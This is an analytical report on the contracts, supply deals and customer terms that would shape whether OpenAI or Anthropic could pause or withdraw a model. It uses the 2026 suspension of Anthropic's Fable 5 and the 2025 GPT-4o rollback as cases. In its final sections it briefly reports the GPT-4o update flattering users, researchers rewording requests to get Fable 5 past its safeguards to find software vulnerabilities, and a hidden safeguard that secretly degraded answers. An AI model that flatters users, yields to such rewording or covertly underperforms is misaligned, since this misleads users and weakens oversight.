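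The promise has an exception for cases where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". The companies probably had technical features in mind. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amazon's customers are to receive the Stateful Runtime Environment, which helps developers manage the data that AI agents use.

The same words could affect safeguards. For example, OpenAI might decide to release a model only with a new system for checking users' identities, which Azure does not yet support. If the safeguard counts as a necessary capability and Microsoft declines to build it, OpenAI can launch on another cloud. But if Microsoft wants to build it and needs three months, OpenAI may have to wait, because Microsoft has not declined to support it.

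Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft both cannot host a model and chooses not to. If Microsoft could host a model but refused because it considered the model unsafe, the exception would not apply, and OpenAI might be unable to launch the model anywhere. That would give Microsoft a veto on safety grounds. The companies probably didn't intend this, and the full contract may use clearer language. A court would probably prefer a reading that let OpenAI host the model elsewhere.

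The clause could also put some pressure on OpenAI after a pause. OpenAI may want to restart with the cloud that has the strongest monitoring or the fewest users. If that cloud isn't Azure, OpenAI needs Microsoft's agreement or has to launch the model on Azure first. The announced terms set no minimum gap between the two launches, so OpenAI might only have to launch on Azure an hour earlier.

### The Deployment Safety Board

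In October 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman suggested to Musk that its safety board should act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. OpenAI and Microsoft later built something similar for the models they shared, a joint Deployment Safety Board. They established its processes in 2021, according to Microsoft's response to the UK government before its AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023).

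Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would go to the board for review before its "first release or downstream deployment". The review included tests of what the model could do. The phrase "downstream deployment" matters for a pause because it suggests that Microsoft needed a review before using a model itself, even if OpenAI had already released it. Most safety policies bind only the developer that wrote them, but this process also applied to Microsoft as the licensee.

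Microsoft's description leaves out how the board reached decisions. If either company's members could block a deployment, OpenAI could stop Microsoft from deploying a model on safety grounds. If the board only gave advice, or Microsoft could outvote OpenAI, OpenAI's protection was much weaker. It is also unclear whether the contract required the review or the companies had adopted it as a shared practice. If it was only a shared practice, OpenAI could not sue Microsoft for ignoring it.

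In the only reported case that tested the board, Microsoft acted without its clearance. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tried GPT-4 on real users in India through its search engine Bing, before OpenAI had released the model and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarises an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Windows Central, in an article that also covers the India test and Altman's removal, reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

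If the account is right, Microsoft deployed a model that OpenAI was still withholding. Microsoft had access to the model and decided for itself that the test could proceed. The summary mentions no penalty for Microsoft. OpenAI would have had trouble imposing one because it was then negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft and depended on Microsoft's computers.

The incident does not contradict Microsoft's 2023 statement that GPT-4 went through the review process. The board could have reviewed the model after the trial in India but before its general release in 2023. Microsoft might also not have counted a limited trial as a deployment. In either case, people using Bing in India used the same model, and a review protects them only if it happens before the first public test.

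The companies did not mention the board in their October 2025 or April 2026 announcements. The board may still operate under the current agreement, or the companies may have replaced it with separate reviews. OpenAI's safety committee now oversees reviews at OpenAI, and Microsoft has its own Responsible AI Standard. With separate reviews, each company would control its own releases, so Microsoft could deploy a model that OpenAI's review had rejected, provided Microsoft's review approved it and the licence allowed that use.

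## OpenAI's computing contracts as seen in its suppliers' filings

OpenAI had not published a registration statement by early December 2026. It submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on June 8 and now plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). A company that files confidentially must publish the document at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors, so OpenAI's own account of its contracts may appear within months. The date could change again, since Altman said in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

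Anthropic's S-1 sets out when the company can leave its main cloud agreements. Outsiders have to piece together the terms of OpenAI's agreements from suppliers' filings, announcements and leaks.

### The size of the commitments

Published totals of OpenAI's commitments differ because they count different things. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) puts its purchase commitments at about $665 billion, mostly for computing, based on The Information's review of OpenAI's financial statements. The same statements showed no debt on March 31. PitchBook (2026) counts more than $1.15 trillion of obligations because it includes deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Some of that larger total is probably for chips OpenAI plans to buy but hasn't firmly ordered.

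AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts in mid-November. The table starts from that count, which takes contracts at face value and includes some amounts that are only upper limits. "Not established" means the evidence used here doesn't settle the point, though a contract or filing might.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Payment due regardless of use | OpenAI's exit |
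|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300bn | Large payments from 2027 | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $250bn | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon | About $138bn | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| CoreWeave | About $22bn | Not established | Not established | Partly cancellable |
| Cerebras | More than $20bn | Three or four years per block, extendable to five | Yes | If Cerebras misses delivery dates or service levels |

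The Amazon and CoreWeave amounts come from subtraction. AIStockWire lists $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion minimum leaves $138 billion for OpenAI. The Oracle, Azure and Amazon amounts add up to $688 billion, which matches the value of the OpenAI contracts for which the tracker found no cancellation terms. The other $42.4 billion is with CoreWeave and Cerebras.

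CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out GPUs, has filed a redacted copy of its master services agreement with OpenAI, so readers can inspect the general terms directly. The label "partly cancellable" comes from the tracker and doesn't show what would let OpenAI cancel or what it would still owe.

### What the accounts imply about exits

Companies usually leave contracts they can cancel freely out of their reported purchase commitments. Cerebras, for example, excludes agreements it can cancel without penalty. If OpenAI's accountants use a similar definition, OpenAI cannot cancel most of the $665 billion in commitments without penalty.

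Under US accounting rules, a supplier's remaining performance obligations, often called its backlog, generally include only the part of a contract that the customer can't cancel without a substantial penalty. If a customer signed a five-year contract at $10 billion a year but could cancel without penalty on 90 days' notice, the supplier would report a backlog of about $2.5 billion, not $50 billion.

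Oracle reported a backlog of $638 billion on May 31, 2026. According to *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Oracle's annual report attributes a $500 billion increase to "certain significant cloud contracts" without naming the customers. OpenAI's contract is very probably among them. If the contract's full $300 billion is in the backlog, it makes up about 47% of the total, and OpenAI is unlikely to have the right to end the contract cheaply.

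However, a substantial penalty can be much less than the full price. Oracle would report the same backlog if OpenAI could leave by paying, say, two years' fees. It would also report the same backlog if OpenAI could suspend the contract for six months and add six months at the end, because Oracle would still collect the same total. We therefore can't tell from the backlog whether the contract allows suspension, the kind of term that would help most in a pause.

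Suppliers write their filings to warn investors of risks. If OpenAI had a broad right to stop paying on safety grounds, it would be a serious risk to Oracle or Cerebras, and either company would probably have to mention it. Neither mentions one, which is modest evidence that no such right exists. It is much weaker evidence against a narrow right, such as postponing one delivery by 60 days, because a supplier might consider that too small to report.

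Suppliers also can't reveal how OpenAI's contracts interact, such as whether a default on one would trigger a default on another. The published evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's contracts would prevent it from pausing. In discussing the $688 billion, AIStockWire notes that missing cancellation terms don't mean OpenAI can cancel.

### Cerebras

The most detailed account of an OpenAI supply contract is in the May 13, 2026 prospectus of Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of capacity for inference (running finished models), which Cerebras expects to deliver in blocks between 2026 and 2028. OpenAI is "contractually obligated" to buy this capacity and has an option on another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030.

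The prospectus calls these take-or-pay commitments. OpenAI starts paying as Cerebras delivers each block, and also reimburses some data centre costs. If the contract is worth $20 billion and each block runs for three or four years, the full 750 megawatts would cost about $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI would owe about $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion during a 90-day pause, whether or not it used the machines.

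Stopping training would have little direct effect on this capacity, because OpenAI uses it to run existing models. Withdrawing a model could leave the capacity idle unless OpenAI ran another model on it. The effect of delaying a release would fall between these two. Cerebras was a launch partner for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its second-quarter results (Cerebras, 2026), and OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Under take-or-pay, such a delay wouldn't reduce the fees for machines Cerebras had already delivered.

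OpenAI can terminate part or all of the agreement if Cerebras delivers late or its service fails too often. Cerebras's summary mentions no right for OpenAI to terminate without a reason or to suspend payments. A pause would therefore be cheapest before delivery, and OpenAI might benefit from a late delivery because it could then terminate.

The agreement also gives OpenAI financial reasons to keep buying:

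- OpenAI holds a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for 33.4 million Cerebras shares at almost no cost. At the offering price of $185, those shares were worth about $6.2 billion. OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys the full 2,000 megawatts, and the warrant expires soon after its purchase commitments and payments end.
- OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion at 6% interest. Cerebras can repay the loan in computing services, in which case OpenAI waives the interest. By June, Cerebras had made all its repayments that way and expected to continue. A lab that has paused may need cash more than computing, but these repayments bring it only computing.

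Cerebras also accepted an exclusivity term. It has told investors that its agreement with OpenAI restricts it from selling certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI. If OpenAI left machines idle, Cerebras might need OpenAI's consent to rent them to some of the most likely customers. That makes it harder for OpenAI to recover money during a pause, but it gives OpenAI some control over whether a rival lab uses the idle machines to continue the work OpenAI has stopped. Anthropic lacks that control under the published terms of its SpaceX deal.

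### Oracle

Oracle builds and runs large data centres for OpenAI as part of Stargate, OpenAI's main data centre programme. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Oracle reported in a filing of June 30, 2025 that a contract with one unnamed customer was worth more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. PitchBook puts OpenAI's bill at $60 billion a year from 2027, which would total $300 billion over five years. If both figures describe OpenAI, the difference may come from later orders or from a fee that rises as Oracle finishes more buildings.

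If the Oracle contract requires payment regardless of use, OpenAI would owe Oracle alone about $15 billion during a 90-day pause, at $60 billion a year. PitchBook says OpenAI's commitments "do not flex downward", but this is an analyst's reading, and Oracle has not published contract terms that would confirm it.

Stopping training would probably affect Oracle's sites more than Cerebras's. On November 20, Oracle said its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model, was nearly complete. It also expected to hand over Nvidia racks at its next large campus, Shackelford, within weeks. If OpenAI's fees to Oracle start on delivery, as its fees to Cerebras do, each handover makes a pause more expensive.

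Oracle made those remarks in a post on X that mainly addressed doubts about its finances. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company said it had "secured all the funding we need" for the contract, partly through a $20 billion sale of debt and shares. Oracle also dismissed in advance any media report to the contrary. The post concerns Oracle's ability to build the data centres, not OpenAI's ability to pay for them.

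Some of Oracle's newer contracts would make a pause easier for Oracle to bear. Oracle said most of the growth in its backlog between December 2025 and May 2026 came from customers who paid for GPUs in advance or supplied their own. Verdict puts the hardware in these arrangements at $75 billion. Oracle needs to raise less money for such contracts, so it could more easily agree to postpone the remaining payments. The customer has already spent money on the GPUs, but it may be able to move or sell them if it owns them.

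OpenAI's original contract predates this growth, so these arrangements probably don't cover most of it.

### How far the headline figures bend

Announced AI deals often change in size. But most of the documented changes involve plans or investments, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI could reduce a signed purchase commitment.

The largest reduction was in Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI, which went from a $100 billion letter of intent to a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Letters of intent usually don't bind either side. The money would have gone to OpenAI, so the change shows that OpenAI's funding can shrink without necessarily reducing its bills.

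OpenAI's latest funding round shrank too. In September the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that weak investor interest led it to lower its target to at most $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI had received about $11 billion by November 6.

OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, according to Capacity. A July presentation raised the computing target by 43%, to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI can lower this target without anyone's consent, unlike its contractual commitments.

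The reported value of a deal can change even if its terms don't. In January, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) cited unnamed people in estimating the deal at more than $10 billion. In May, Cerebras valued the January deal, for the same 750 megawatts, at more than $20 billion. The earlier estimate may have left out some costs or assumed a shorter term.

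The clearest renegotiation of a signed OpenAI contract was the April 2026 change to Microsoft's exclusivity, and the companies announced no cut to OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment as part of it. Anthropic amended its supply deals with Google and SpaceX to buy more. Suppliers readily agree to sell more during a shortage, so these amendments are poor evidence that they would let a lab buy less than it had committed to during a pause.

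### Why a supplier might resist or renegotiate

OpenAI would probably need help from its suppliers sooner than Anthropic would. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter, including share-based pay, was about $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's $567 million. OpenAI expects revenue to grow from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, but The Information reports that it could use up $40 billion of cash that year (Radar Digital).

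If OpenAI stopped all sales for 90 days in 2027, it would lose about $26 billion of its projected revenue, more than the funding round it is struggling to complete. Its cash use for the year could rise from $40 billion to as much as $66 billion, though some costs would fall with sales. Even a delayed release could be expensive, since OpenAI would be $35 billion short of its plan if revenue only doubled in 2027.

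OpenAI can delay a model or leave machines idle without causing a supplier to lose money, as long as it keeps paying. If it stops paying, the supplier gets into trouble because it has usually made financial commitments of its own. Cerebras, for example, signed non-cancellable data centre leases worth about $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and another $1.6 billion in the second, together more than seven times its 2025 revenue of $510 million. It raised $6.2 billion from its share offering, so it could survive some delay, but it would still owe its landlords while OpenAI paused.

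Oracle is much larger but also exposed to a halt in OpenAI's payments. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was negative $23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. It expects the figure to turn positive in the first half of 2028 and to exceed $30 billion in the fiscal year that begins in June 2028 (Dina). If OpenAI owes $60 billion a year, six months without payment would cost Oracle $30 billion, about as much as its target for that whole fiscal year.

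This dependence gives a supplier reason to resist a request for relief, but it can also make the supplier willing to compromise. Suppose OpenAI pays a supplier $6 billion a year and asks to pay half that for one year. If the supplier owes lenders and landlords $4 billion a year, accepting would leave it $1 billion short, before its other costs.

If the supplier refuses and OpenAI defaults, the supplier's income depends on the market. In a weak market, it might need six months to find a tenant at 80% of the old price. It would then receive only $2.4 billion in the first year, so it should prefer OpenAI's $3 billion, provided it can cover the shortfall. In a strong market, it might immediately find a tenant at 20% above the old price and receive $7.2 billion. It would then have little reason to offer OpenAI a discount, but it might willingly release OpenAI from the contract.

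The market in 2026 looked more like the strong case. Oracle's GPUs were 97.9% in use in the quarter to August, and it renewed or resold GPU capacity at prices 20% above earlier contracts, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. Oracle would probably have agreed to take back a modest amount of capacity from OpenAI, but OpenAI would then have had to pay more for similar capacity after the pause. Few customers could take over a whole gigawatt campus at short notice, so the 20% premium may not apply to the largest sites.

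Suppliers with expensive debt are less able to accept a delay. In November, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler saw little near-term contract risk for large cloud providers, but more for companies that mainly rent out computing if the shortage eases (EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026)). Even if such a company wanted to grant OpenAI a delay, it might need its lenders' consent.

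An industry-wide pause would suddenly ease the shortage. Suppliers would have trouble finding other tenants, so they would have more reason to accept reduced payments from OpenAI. But several labs might ask for relief at the same time, and a supplier that could afford to help one might not be able to help all of them.

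## Customer contracts and the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

Under the standard contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI write for businesses, a customer that loses access to a model has little to sue for. Large customers negotiate separate agreements, most of which are private. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces.

### Anthropic's standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use Claude through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. They give the customer access to "the Services" without promising any particular model. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the customer pays published rates for what it uses, so it owes nothing for a model it can't use.

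Either side can terminate a standard customer contract for convenience, but Anthropic has to give 30 days' notice, while the customer can leave immediately. Anthropic could end all of these contracts within about a month and still owe its cloud suppliers for years.

Anthropic can also suspend part or all of the service immediately, on any of these grounds:

- It reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services".
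- It reasonably believes the customer is breaking the law or Anthropic's usage rules.
- It reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving the customer, or that doing so would materially raise its costs.
- A vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide the service.

Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from such a suspension. It must restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the cause is gone.

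None of these grounds mentions a danger the model poses to other people. The first comes closest, but a model that helps criminals attack hospitals is not obviously a risk to Anthropic's service. Anthropic would have a better case if the model could attack Anthropic's own systems, or if someone had found a way around its safeguards. The terms also provide that neither party counts as the drafter, which weakens the usual rule that courts read unclear wording against the company that wrote it.

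The other grounds could apply to a pause indirectly. If Anthropic could run a model safely only with expensive human monitoring, the extra cost might justify suspending it. If SpaceX ended its computing deal with Anthropic, Anthropic could suspend the customers it could no longer serve, but not if Anthropic had cancelled the deal itself.

Anthropic's suspension clause predates the events of June 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same wording on May 11 in *Unilateral Suspension Right*. The service counts similar clauses at 263 of the 352 platforms it follows.

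If Anthropic withdrew a model without a valid ground, the customer would still recover little. Suppose a company spends $1 million a month on Claude and loses access to the model. It pays a competitor $1.3 million a month for the same work and loses $2 million of profit while it switches. Under the ordinary rule on damages, it could claim the extra $300,000 a month and perhaps the lost profit. Anthropic's terms exclude both lost profits and the cost of substitute services, which would leave the company with almost nothing to claim. The terms also cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the claim in this example would be too small to reach the cap.

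A customer with a complaint must try to settle it informally for 45 days before going to private arbitration, and cannot join a class action. It can still ask a court for an injunction in the meantime. Because arbitration is private, the lack of well-known customer lawsuits against Anthropic is only weak evidence that customers have not complained.

Anthropic promises no minimum uptime in these terms and provides the service "as available". A large customer may well have negotiated better terms. Kahn says the multi-year deals Anthropic has been offering are non-cancellable, and a customer that gives up its right to cancel has good reason to ask for a promise about service in return.

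Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, so it could add a right to suspend a model on safety grounds without negotiating. Adding that right to its contracts with Amazon or Google would require negotiation.

### OpenAI's standard terms

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 gave the company less freedom. Outside intellectual property disputes, OpenAI could end the contract early only if the customer failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days, became insolvent or closed. It could suspend the service if the law required it, if the customer broke the rules, or if suspension was necessary to deal with a "Security Emergency". A model that turns out to be too capable probably doesn't count as a Security Emergency, because OpenAI promised to restore access once the customer had resolved the problem, which suggests an incident on the customer's side.

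To withdraw a model, OpenAI would more likely have used its right to update the service. If an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI had to notify the customer. The customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice.

ConductAtlas records that a newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026. A copy ConductAtlas captured in August still contains the five-day window, but other terms may have changed.

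A minimum spending commitment may weaken a customer's right to leave. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, any unpaid minimum falls due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". It is unclear whether leaving because OpenAI removed a model counts. If it doesn't, a customer that promised to spend $12 million over a year and left after paying $5 million would owe $7 million for a service it no longer receives. It might prefer to stay and use OpenAI's other models. The commitment would therefore protect OpenAI's income during a pause.

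OpenAI also promised that its service would match its documentation in all material respects, so a customer could argue that withdrawing a documented model broke that promise. Damages exclude lost profits and cannot exceed the previous twelve months' payments. But these limits don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a customer might argue that a deliberate withdrawal was misconduct. That argument looks weak if OpenAI had real evidence of danger, but would be stronger if OpenAI had used safety as a pretext for dropping an unprofitable product.

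The 2025 agreement let OpenAI terminate and refund what the customer had prepaid if it reasonably believed that a service was likely to attract an intellectual property infringement claim, and it could neither obtain the rights nor replace the service at reasonable cost. OpenAI had no similar right for a model it believed to be dangerous.

### Retirement with notice and withdrawal without it

AI companies regularly retire old models to free up computers for new ones. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date.

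Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. It gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months in 2025. It has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025, which is little more than the minimum.

The 60-day notice period is probably a policy and not a contractual promise. The commercial terms list several documents that form part of the contract, and the retirement page is not among them. The terms also replace all other understandings about the service. A customer could argue that it relied on the published notice period, but giving less notice would probably hurt Anthropic more through lost trust than through damages.

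The table applies Anthropic's standard terms to three ways of taking one model away.

| | Scheduled retirement | Same-day withdrawal under a government order | Same-day withdrawal by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 60 days | Reasonable efforts to notify | Breaks the 60-day policy |
| Anthropic's legal ground | No promise of a particular model | Service prohibited by law, and force majeure | No promise of a particular model; perhaps "a risk to" the service |
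| Anthropic's liability | None likely | None if the order covers the customer | Small, because the terms exclude most losses |
| Customer's right to leave | Any time | Any time | Any time |

Withdrawing a model with 60 days' notice differs less in law than in practice from withdrawing it without notice. With 60 days' notice, a customer can test the replacement and change its software. If the model is withdrawn without notice on a Friday evening, any product that calls it by name stops working unless the customer has set up a fallback.

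Even a customer with a fallback model may not be able to switch to it immediately. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to check first whether their promises to their own customers, their rules on data, or sector regulations require a review before they switch models. For example, a bank that has validated one model for assessing loans may have to validate its replacement too.

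OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) describe credits that customers buy in advance, and Anthropic may also require prepayment. If a lab withdraws one model, customers can normally spend their credits on others, but if it withdrew every model, they would have nothing to spend them on. OpenAI's 2025 agreement made fees generally non-refundable.

### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Many businesses buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft along with their other cloud services. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. EconoTimes reports that the share was 11% in 2023.

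The larger this share, the more Anthropic depends on other companies to withdraw a model. Anthropic itself operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry and on some of the versions sold through Amazon and Google. But Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock, Google also runs a version itself, and both companies set their own retirement dates. Google Cloud lists Fable 5's retirement as no sooner than June 8, 2027, only one day before Anthropic's date.

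Who can switch the model off matters more in an emergency withdrawal. If Amazon runs the model, Anthropic may need Amazon's cooperation or a contractual right to recall it. The public doesn't know whether the marketplace contracts contain such a right. Amazon could object that it had promised the model to its own customers, as Microsoft might if OpenAI withdrew a model from it.

Anthropic may also find it harder to warn cloud customers. It emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but it tells cloud customers to check the retirement dates themselves.

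### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon then found that by rewording their requests, they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable them for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

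| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General release | Release to a small group |
| June 12 | Withdrawn from everyone | Withdrawn from everyone |
| June 26 | Still unavailable | Approved for selected US organisations |
| June 30 | Government lifts controls | Government lifts controls |
| July 1 | Returns on Anthropic's own services, with cloud marketplaces to follow | Restored for selected US organisations, with talks on other partners |

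Customers went without Fable 5 for about 18 days, six times as long as it had been on sale.

The models returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. According to Tech Policy Press, the letter also allowed access for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Until then, the order had barred some of Anthropic's staff from the model they were supposed to fix. In a voluntary pause, Anthropic could have kept them working on it.

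To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing, quick reports of serious safeguard failures, and computing capacity for government research. DW reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, seen by Reuters, listed a commitment to detect and address security risks among the reasons.

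Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic maintained throughout that the flaw was minor. Its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

### The legal basis

The order was a letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

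The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions applied to foreign nationals of every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The main legal doubt is whether using Fable 5 counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

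The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because a skilled engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreign person in the United States as an export.

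A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on June 23. The controls ended a week later.

Anthropic's contracts allowed it to suspend the service if it reasonably believed the law prohibited providing it, and a signed letter from the Commerce Department plainly supports such a belief. The suspension would have been within the contracts' terms even if a court had later struck down the order.

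Customers whose users were all American had a better argument, because the order did not prohibit Anthropic from serving them and the right to suspend depends on whether the law prohibits service to the particular customer. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and a company that breaks export law risks severe penalties. Anthropic could also rely on its force majeure clause, which covers any circumstance beyond a party's reasonable control and does not list specific events.

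An American customer could reply that Anthropic had an alternative. The terms oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service, so Anthropic could have restored access within days to companies that proved who their users were. This argument gets stronger the longer a suspension lasts, so it would probably have failed on June 12 but might have succeeded after three months. In practice, customers would have had little to gain from bringing a claim, given the limits on damages, and the 45-day period for informal settlement would have outlasted the suspension.

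### What customers and resellers received

Anthropic apologised to its customers on June 12 and thanked them for their patience on June 30. It did not mention refunds, credits or payments to cloud resellers in either announcement. Customers who paid by usage did not pay for Fable 5 while it was unavailable, and they could still use other models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

When Fable 5 returned, subscribers on several plans could use it for up to half their weekly limit until July 7 and needed usage credits after that. Anthropic did not describe this as compensation.

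Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost sales of Fable 5 for longer than Anthropic did, because it reached their customers later. Whether they received anything in return is not public. Amazon would have been poorly placed to complain, because its researchers wrote the report that led to the order. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that media accounts differ on whether Amazon took its findings to Anthropic before it went to the White House. The article quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who said that Amazon also sells rival models and will often see Anthropic as an enemy.

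The suspension did little visible damage to Anthropic's finances. Its revenue kept growing in the third quarter, though more slowly. Lost trust may have contributed to the slowdown, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other causes.

The order could have delayed Anthropic's initial public offering. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimated chance that Anthropic would go public by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, though its median forecast date stayed in mid-December. Anthropic went public in November.

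### A government order and a company's own choice

The June case shows that Anthropic can withdraw its best model from everyone within hours and that the cloud marketplaces will follow. Outsiders could reasonably have doubted this before June. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it would re-enable access on all three clouds, which suggests that it controls access there or at least coordinates it.

The suspension is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic could suspend a model by choice. The cloud companies had their own reasons to obey an export control, including not wanting to be the distributor that kept a restricted model online. If Anthropic alone had judged the model dangerous, Amazon might have asked for evidence or pointed to its own researchers' view of the risk.

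Anthropic would also lose its two clearest legal protections, because no law would prohibit the service and the decision would be within its own control. It would have to rely on the absence of any promise about a particular model, a generous reading of "risk to" the service, and the limits on damages. Those are probably enough with standard customers, but they may not be with a customer whose negotiated contract names a model or guarantees uptime.

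Customers might also react differently to a voluntary pause. In June 2026, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it expected to restore access soon, so customers had reason to wait. A company that withdraws a model because it believes the model is dangerous can't honestly offer the same reassurance. But some customers value a supplier that acts on its own warnings, and they may prefer a company that chooses to stop over one that a government can stop without notice.

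Withdrawing Fable 5 caused little disruption because it had been on sale for only three days. Few businesses could have built much on it, and most still had working software for the previous model. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for a year would disrupt far more of them, even though the contract terms would be the same.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written while the models were offline, argues that the suspension is not evidence that anyone can make Anthropic pause. It defines a governed pause as one that applies to building the next model, takes effect before release, and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. The June order met none of these conditions.

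That objection is fair if the question is who can stop Anthropic from training a model. It matters less for customer contracts, because stopping training doesn't break any promise to customers. Their contracts matter only when a company restricts or withdraws a model they already use, and the June suspension tested that situation.

The same essay describes how customers and researchers changed Anthropic's behaviour without making a contractual claim. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that secretly weakened its answers to anyone flagged as using it to develop a rival frontier model. Researchers found a description of the safeguard in the model's documentation within hours. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. Public criticism worked far faster than arbitration would have, and could similarly pressure a company to end a pause early.

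### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is a closer precedent for a voluntary decision, though on a much smaller scale. On April 25 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. It later acknowledged that the behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

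OpenAI could not have used a legal prohibition to excuse the rollback, because no government had ordered it. But it had little need for an excuse, since customers kept a working version of the same model and lost only an update that was a few days old. The agreement OpenAI published that May let customers leave if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and returning to the earlier GPT-4o would probably not have qualified.

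Both withdrawals were easier because the company had an acceptable older model to offer, which will not always be true. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on June 15, 2026, three days after customers lost Fable 5, under a schedule it had set in April. It could retire Opus 4.8, which replaced Fable 5 for many users in June, as early as May 28, 2027, twelve days before the earliest retirement date for Fable 5. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, so it could bring one back in an emergency if it had computers free to run it.

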